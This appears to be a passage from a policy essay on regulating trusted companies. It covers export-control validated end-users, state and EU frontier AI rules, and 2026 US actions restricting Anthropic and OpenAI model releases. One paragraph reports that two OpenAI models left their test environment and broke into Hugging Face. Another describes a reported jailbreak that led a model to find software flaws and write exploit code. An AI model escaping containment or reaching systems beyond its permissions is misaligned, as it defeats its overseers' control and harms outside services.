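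The department had started the program without negotiating visits to validated companies with China. As a stopgap, it used a 2004 agreement with China that covered visits under ordinary licenses, and it asked validated companies to obtain a statement from the Chinese government for their shipments. This brought back some of the paperwork the program was supposed to remove, and one company said some of its suppliers preferred to keep using licenses.

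The department also had no settled procedures for choosing which companies to visit or for conducting the visits. Its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of none. Officials had not visited any of the first five companies before approving them, because the committee already knew them from their many license applications. This resembles the advantage that Carpenter predicted for drug companies the FDA knows well. A long licensing history is relevant evidence, but here it also replaced a visit that might have turned up something new.

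GAO recommended suspending the program in China until the two governments had agreed on reviews and the department had written procedures for them. The department disagreed, saying that the 2004 agreement let it inspect companies, that it already had procedures for selecting them, and that it had to work out each review case by case. GAO replied that the selection procedures were only a draft, which other agencies had not cleared and which the department would not let GAO see. GAO accepted that reviews should be tailored to each company but still wanted general rules to make them consistent. GAO seems to have been right about this, since the department was relying on inspections it did not yet know how to carry out.

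However, ordinary licenses were not a very secure alternative. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, the department approved 1,466 licenses to send chip-making equipment and materials to China. About 62% required a visit after shipment, but GAO found that such visits remained limited, and the department did not allow it to publish how many took place. Validated status weakened oversight by removing the review before each shipment, but the later checks were weak under both systems.

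The program's benefits were also small at first. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chip-making equipment or materials had received any under the program. The program had handled about 6% of chip-making equipment exports to China since the first approvals. The department had hoped to spend the time it saved on less familiar buyers, but one of its officials doubted this would happen because the number of other license applications was rising every year.

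### The case of SMIC

Another of the first five companies was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), then China's most advanced chip maker. It was not one of the two companies that the Wisconsin Project had considered unfit. SMIC left the program in 2016, at its own request and not because of any "activities of concern", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

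In December 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce put SMIC on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply. The department cited evidence that SMIC dealt with organizations of concern in China's military industry. An official said there was "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). Another official described the restrictions as preemptive, because SMIC could not yet make the most advanced chips and would need American tools to do so.

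The department may have been wrong to trust SMIC in 2007 and taken 13 years to find out. Alternatively, SMIC's customers may have changed after 2007, or the US government may have become less willing to accept risks it already knew about. The department did not say when the military use began, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In any case, a chip maker can follow every rule about how it uses its equipment and still sell chips to a customer who works for the military. The department can reduce this risk by screening a chip maker's customers, as it later did more explicitly.

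### Wider permissions for chip factories and data centers

In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The program already included factories in China owned by two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix. A year later the bureau widened their permissions to cover nearly everything they needed from American suppliers to make their main types of memory chip, according to the Federal Register. The main exception was extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

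The Bureau of Industry and Security presented these permissions partly as a favor to an ally. Its *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) describes close consultations with the South Korean government and says the permissions fit the two countries' partnership. Validated companies still had to use American goods only for civilian purposes, get US approval of their customers in advance, protect the technology and keep detailed records. But a Chinese chip maker with an equally good record would probably not have received such a broad permission.

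In October 2024 the bureau extended the program to data centers that use advanced AI chips. The new version covered countries where exporters needed a license for such chips, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) requires much more information from applicants than the 2007 rule did. An applicant must list its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevent it. It must also disclose its dealings with organizations on US restricted lists, describe its physical security, cybersecurity and controls on staff access, and explain how much computing power its different uses require.

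After approval, the company must report twice a year on which chips its data center has, how it is using their computing power and who its customers are. These reports could reveal a change in the company's behavior much sooner than a new application would. They still depend on the company's honesty, although officials can inspect its records and premises. The bureau can also add conditions for each company, such as a limit on the computing power it may provide to countries of concern.

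The applicant's government must also assure the United States that the company will use the technology safely and securely. This could help prevent the problem GAO found in China, where companies had agreed to inspections that their government could block. But a careful company can fail to qualify because its government won't cooperate.

### The trusted companies of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of some AI models and of advanced chips to most of the world. It limited how many chips each country could import but gave trusted companies ways around these limits. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes two classes of validated company.

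A universal validated end-user could build data centers almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries under a single authorization. Only companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for this status. A national validated end-user could be from any country not under an arms embargo, but its authorization covered only specified locations and capped how much it could build in each country. A company with excellent security could therefore be limited to national status because of where it was headquartered.

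Even universal companies had to limit where they put their chips. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, an American company with 100,000 controlled chips would have to keep at least 50,000 at home and could put at most 25,000 outside the allied group. To place all 25,000 there, it would need to spread them over at least four countries, since each could have no more than 7,000.

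Like the output floor for banks, these limits would reduce the damage if the government trusted the wrong company. They would also reduce how much computing power another government could gain by seizing a data center.

The limits were never really tested, because companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025 (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. A July 2026 copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile still included guidelines for validated data centers, so the rescission does not seem to have removed the data center program entirely.

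### Why three chip factories lost their status

On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would remove Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations from the program, along with a former Intel plant in Dalian. The removal took effect on December 31. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the bureau called the program a "Biden-era loophole" and said that requiring licenses would put the companies on a par with their competitors. It pointed out that no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege.

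The companies do not seem to have lost their authorizations because of their conduct. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports only that the committee had decided to remove them, and mentions no violation or criterion they had stopped meeting. The committee might have had confidential evidence against them, but the bureau said it intended to give them licenses to keep running their existing factories. It would be unlikely to do that if it thought they were passing equipment to the Chinese military.

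The government's policy had changed. The bureau said it did not intend to license any expansion of the factories or upgrades to their technology. A government may reasonably not want more advanced chip production in China, even if the factories' owners are honest. Validated status did not suit that policy because it let the companies import new equipment without asking permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reasons are weaker. "Loophole" is a poor description of a program that began in 2007 under President Bush and that the Biden administration widened through a published rule. The bureau's argument about competitors also contradicts the program's original purpose, because in 2025 it treated as unfair the better access it had promised reliable companies in 2007. If the aim was equal treatment, the bureau could also have considered validating American-owned factories, since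 the 2007 rule allowed subsidiaries of US companies to apply.

In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security had tied removal more closely to a company's conduct and circumstances, explaining that it might revoke a company's status after a material change, for example if the company no longer met the criteria. But the regulation makes an authorization "subject to revision, suspension or revocation" without requiring a reason. The 2018 act also let the bureau remove the companies without asking for public comment, and it limits court review of export decisions.

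This weakens the incentive the program was meant to create. A company may spend years building a clean record and a costly compliance system, then lose the benefit because a new administration has different priorities. AI developers would face the same risk if a government offered them faster approvals in return for expensive safety work. They would have more reason to invest if the law let the government revoke their status only for poor conduct or a new danger, though the government would then find it harder to change its policy.

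The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the removals would lead to 1,000 more license applications a year, which would take a total of 495 hours to fill in and submit, or about half an hour each. The estimate leaves out the time officials spend reviewing applications and the time companies spend waiting for an answer, which probably matters more to a chip factory. Two validated companies told GAO in 2008 that the program helped them plan ahead because it removed some of the uncertainty of licensing.

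The government then gave the companies annual licenses for 2026. If these cover most of what the factories need, the number of extra applications could be far below the bureau's estimate. The companies can plan a year at a time, which is better than waiting for a decision on each shipment but worse than having a permission with no end date. They need new approval for 2027, and the government can change the terms without finding that they did anything wrong. The program continued after the companies were removed from it, and its rules for admitting new ones were still in force in August 2026.

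## AI laws and bills that sort developers

Almost nothing in American law on frontier AI has officials judge companies one at a time, as they do in the validated end-user program. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on developers' safety frameworks, and all three use computing power and revenue to determine which companies are covered. The European Union comes closer to treating developers according to their conduct, because it promises easier supervision to those that sign a voluntary code. Several American proposals would give officials more power over developers than the state laws do, but few would reward a good record.

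### The state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

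SB 53 sets two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same numbers.

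Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for instance if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

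The three laws differ mainly in how they check and punish:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file details of their owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers must hire an outside auditor | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
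| Maximum penalty for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The Illinois column is based on a version of the bill from before its final passage, though Levi and colleagues confirm that the signed law requires yearly audits.

These tiers are based on size, so a large developer with a spotless record must file the same reports as one that has often broken its promises. Past conduct matters mainly after a violation, when New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty to $3 million. That is only 0.6% of annual revenue even for a developer that barely passes the revenue threshold.

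Two large developers can still have different duties, because each writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. The laws therefore give developers a legal reason to promise less in their frameworks.

California's legislators seem to have wanted thresholds that require little judgment. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider how simple they are to apply, whether a company can tell in advance that they cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A tier based on developers' conduct would be hard to apply, predict and verify.

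Simple thresholds can also miss important companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, these put only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By these estimates, the state laws would reach xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. But outside estimates of computing power may be wrong or incomplete, and the laws also cover a company that has only begun to train such a model.

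New York's law gives regulators slightly more room to treat trusted developers differently. Large developers must report on internal risks every three months unless the state's new AI office agrees to another schedule, and DWT advises them to consider asking for one. The office could let developers it trusts report less often. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself. New York's office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write further rules. Even so, the office would probably struggle to excuse a trusted company from duties that the act places on every large developer.

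These laws give developers a good chance to defend themselves. For the main violations in New York and Illinois, the attorney general must sue, so a court decides whether the company pays. New York also requires a large developer to have an ownership statement on file before it operates in the state. New York's office can itself impose smaller penalties if the statement is missing or false, but only after notice and a hearing. The developer only has to file the information and pay its share of the office's costs. The requirement is a little like a license, except that the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is trustworthy.

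### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on those with the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act.

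Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation.

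The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories can show they comply with the act by following the code, and that the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it. The Commission also promised to assume good faith if a company had not carried out every commitment right after signing. Companies that don't sign must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that skips a chapter loses the benefits for that chapter, so xAI, which skipped the chapters on transparency and copyright, has to prove by other means that it meets those rules.

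Signatories also expected smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The discount could be large, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, about a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and a large enough discount would partly support that complaint.

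The code resembles a conduct tier because it sorts companies by what they agree to do. But the Commission doesn't examine a company's record before it signs, so a careless developer can join. A careful developer can also refuse to sign because it dislikes the copyright rules. Signing is therefore better evidence that a company will cooperate with regulators than that its models are safe. Performance Track had a similar weakness, since its members differed from nonmembers more in how much they reached out to government than in how well they protected the environment.

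The Commission says it will know less about how companies that haven't signed comply and will need to ask them more questions. This reasoning doesn't depend on signatories being more honest. It is a fair reason to send signatories fewer questionnaires, but a weak one for fining them less after a violation. If a signatory and another company cause the same harm in the same way, the signatory has also broken a promise. The EU's general principle of equal treatment may limit how far the Commission can favor signatories.

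### Credit for a model's predecessor

The code's safety chapter normally requires an outside evaluation of an advanced model, but CSIS describes two exceptions: the developer can't find qualified evaluators, or the new model is similar to an existing one already considered safe enough. Under the second exception, a developer could pay for a full outside evaluation of one model and, if it is considered safe enough, release a close variant without another.

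This approach works much like the FDA's 510(k) route, which relies on a device's similarity to one already on sale. It depends on the earlier model rather than the company's reputation, so even a highly regarded developer can't use it for a model that is really new. That makes it safer than a general privilege for trusted firms. In practice, it still favors established developers, because they are more likely to have a suitable earlier model whose workings they know well.

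Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. A modest change in training can give a model a new ability, and the developer knows far more about the change than the Commission does. Small changes could also add up if each new model were compared only with the previous one, so the exception is much safer if every new model is compared with one that outsiders have fully evaluated.

Industry groups objected that any requirement for outside evaluations went beyond the AI Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions weaken the requirement, but letting each developer decide for itself whether it needs outside evaluators would weaken it more.

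### The first months of EU enforcement

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 developers received them, with one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The copyright questions went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published the required summaries of their training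 data.

If this account is right, the office has begun to treat developers differently according to how they behaved. It looked at whether they had talked to officials and published what the law required, which is more informative than a signature. Some signatories probably received the safety questions too, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed, so lighter supervision evidently still involves some scrutiny.

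OpenAI confirmed that in July two of its models left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI a year earlier. The incident doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, but the Commission's "increased trust" in signatories depends on their being open with the Commission.

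The benefit in fines remains untested. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rules for pursuing fines that the Commission was still drafting in October 2026. Under the draft, the AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. Developers would see the evidence in the case file only through outside advisers. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

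### Licensing and its difficulties

The idea of licensing AI developers predates all these laws. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should issue them for work above a certain level of capability and be able to take them away. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing the same year.

A developer's conduct would matter a great deal under a licensing scheme, because an agency could revoke its license for breaking safety rules. The developer could presumably appeal to the courts, though the early proposals left such details to legislators. Licensing would be a harsh way to sort companies, because it puts them in only two classes, and a company wrongly left without a license can't do the work at all.

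Daniel Carpenter, whose model showed how a neutral FDA could favor familiar drug makers, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They doubted that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI. A drug is a well-defined product, while developers keep modifying AI models and building them into other systems. Regulators can estimate a drug's risks from trials, but nobody knows enough about some AI harms to give them meaningful probabilities. AI may also harm people who don't use it, and many companies share in building and running it. Carpenter and Ezell remained open to approval rules, but thought governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests that approval would rely on.

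Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about defining the product, and see this as a reason to regulate companies instead. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in an earlier California bill. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse than one with a compute threshold, because developers could avoid it by not looking for such abilities. A law covering the company could require regular reports on new capabilities and risks without anyone having to settle where one model ends and the next begins.

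Their rules would apply to developers that spend above a threshold, so a developer would get no credit for its record. The main disputes would be over whether a company had passed the threshold, which courts could settle. The possible duties they list range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They also concede that regulating large developers may not be enough if smaller ones eventually build models that could help make biological weapons.

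### Private verifiers and government examiners

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI systems. A developer would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm from a certified system, so its practices would have affected its legal position.

This would have spared the state from hiring many experts and given developers a reason to take more care. But the verifiers would have depended for business on the companies they judged. A developer that failed with one could presumably have tried another, and verifiers known to be strict might have lost customers. The protection also matters most when a verifier has made a mistake, because that is when a certified system harms someone.

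Illinois limits the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The audit also doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's requirements if the developer also accepted the EU code's safety rules or made a specified kind of agreement with a federal agency. That would avoid duplicate checks, but Illinois would inherit any mistakes made by the EU or the federal agency.

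ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for a federal law, rejects safe harbors. The law would cover developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training, which is again a size tier. The government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks. A permanent team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would then check whether each framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

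A developer's record could change its duties under this plan, but almost always by making them stricter. A safety incident or a whistleblower's report could lead to an extra examination, and some findings could tighten the developer's reporting duties. A good result would never create immunity or a presumption that the company had acted properly. This guards against misplaced trust, but it gives up most of the incentive that a trusted-firm scheme is meant to provide. The plan might even discourage developers from proving that a stronger safety measure is feasible, since the government could then require it of everyone. A company that wants its rivals to bear the same costs might welcome that, but another might prefer not to disclose what it can do.

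Private verifiers could later take over some of the checks on whether developers follow their frameworks. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would go through a government-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. If the two verifiers disagreed widely, the government would investigate. Using two verifiers is a much better safeguard than letting the developer choose alone. It would also produce evidence about how consistent the verifiers are, as alternating state and federal examinations did for banks.

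The blueprint would let senior officials issue an emergency order to halt development or recall a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and its ruling could be appealed in the usual way. An order against a developer that officials wrongly distrusted could therefore last several days, or longer while the court considered an extension, but not indefinitely.

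### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the least strict standards, since its revised version sets no binding federal ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but the executive order of June 2026 only invites companies to give the government early access. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third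 parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

None of these provisions formally depends on a developer's record. Officials might consider it anyway, especially under the MONITOR Act, because a regulator that has to approve each model will learn which companies' test results it can rely on. It might then decide faster on applications from companies it knows well, like the FDA in Carpenter's model. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would learn even more about each company and might come to trust some companies too much, as bank supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank. To prevent this from happening informally, Congress would need to say when the regulator may use a company's record, and require the regulator to explain its decisions so that developers could challenge them.

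## How the US government controlled AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026, without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills, the White House ordered a voluntary review of advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. By July, officials were reportedly choosing which customers could use the newest models first. The department withdrew its order to Anthropic before any court ruled on whether it was lawful, and the White House has not published its rules for reviewing models.

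### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could use to attack important computer networks. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried everyone in Washington. Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

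The White House prepared an order but pulled it after technology executives had already gathered for the signing. Trump signed a milder version on June 2. It cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days.

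The order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes a mandatory license. This limits what officials can do under that section, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Cooper and colleagues read the licensing clause as a prohibition on licensing, which goes further than its wording. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

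A developer that stays out of the review faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or early access to other companies' models. Those benefits would reward developers for cooperating with officials, which a careless developer can do as easily as a careful one.

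### The letter that took Fable and Mythos offline

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a named company that it needs a license for specified exports. Without a license, Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including people in the United States and its own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in a later lawsuit over government records. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, days after launching them.

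The government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user who bypassed the safeguards could reportedly get a model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", or way of bypassing safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read specific code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's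 GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others before launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

The company said no developer, including itself, could currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in a statute.

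Anthropic had a commercial interest in this dispute, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. The law firm Mayer Brown, however, thought the models' reported abilities gave the government some grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. Both could be right, since Mythos may have been dangerous if misused even if this jailbreak was trivial. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, suspending only Anthropic's models did little for security.

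### Releases to approved customers

On June 26 the department sent Anthropic a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners, but left the restrictions on Fable in place.

A regulator worried about misuse could reasonably allow Mythos to be released before Fable, even though Mythos was more powerful and Anthropic had presented Fable as a safer version of it. Officials could vet a small group of Mythos users, while anyone could sign up for Fable and try to get around its safeguards.

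The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited one. The company said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that Sol did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It agreed to the request as a temporary step but said this kind of process should not become ["the long-term default"](#). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills in Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with no law or oversight.

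The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after 18 days. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Officials continued to vet customers, however. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a program that gave selected organizations early access to models with strong cyber abilities. On July 17, CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

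The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise complained to Semafor about the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A company that expects an order if it refuses a request is not really free to refuse. However, OpenAI said it wanted a phased release because of uncertainty about Sol's risks, so it might have agreed anyway, and its agreement alone does not prove that it was coerced.

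### Whether using a model online is an export

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days later, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. The department sends is-informed letters fairly often, usually to tell chip companies they need a license to supply particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

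The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the department's export rules lets it require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk is a poor reason to restrict a Canadian employee of an American software company, even though a spy agency could use a model that writes attack code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

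Even if the models were dangerous enough to control, the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting them. A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States. It can also make a "deemed export" inside the country by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague, that counts as an export to China.

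Someone who uses Fable online does not obviously receive any technology. They type a request, computers at Anthropic's end run the model, and an answer comes back. They never get the source code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

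The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026. Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, since Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because its sponsors may only have wanted to remove doubt.

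The government could answer that access to a model is nearly as good as a copy, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. However, the export rules do not treat a similar risk in ordinary software as a release. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that programmers write, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports.

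Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make an item already covered by the rules. The answer plainly reaches the user, so the government would not have to show that using a model releases the model. But the letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. A narrower letter about specific kinds of answers would have been easier to defend.

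The department had a stronger case for controlling access by Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release. But on June 26 it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, four days before it dropped the remaining controls.

Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that a company has distributed widely, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its best argument, which was that its customers never receive the software.

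Other laws might not have served the government any better. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency law behind them does not let the government restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish technical criteria and control every model that meets them. This would treat equally capable models alike, but the department would still have to show that online access is an export.

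On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never settled whether the order was lawful, and the department could try the same thing with another developer. The department's earlier opinions would count against it, but a developer could lose weeks of sales before a judge considered them.

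### The unpublished review framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. A White House official said on August 3 that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials showed the framework to more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). The officials told the companies they did not plan to publish it.

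Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

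Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because an early version may lack abilities that the finished model has. But it leaves a developer little time to fix any problems the government finds, so a bad result is more likely to delay the launch.

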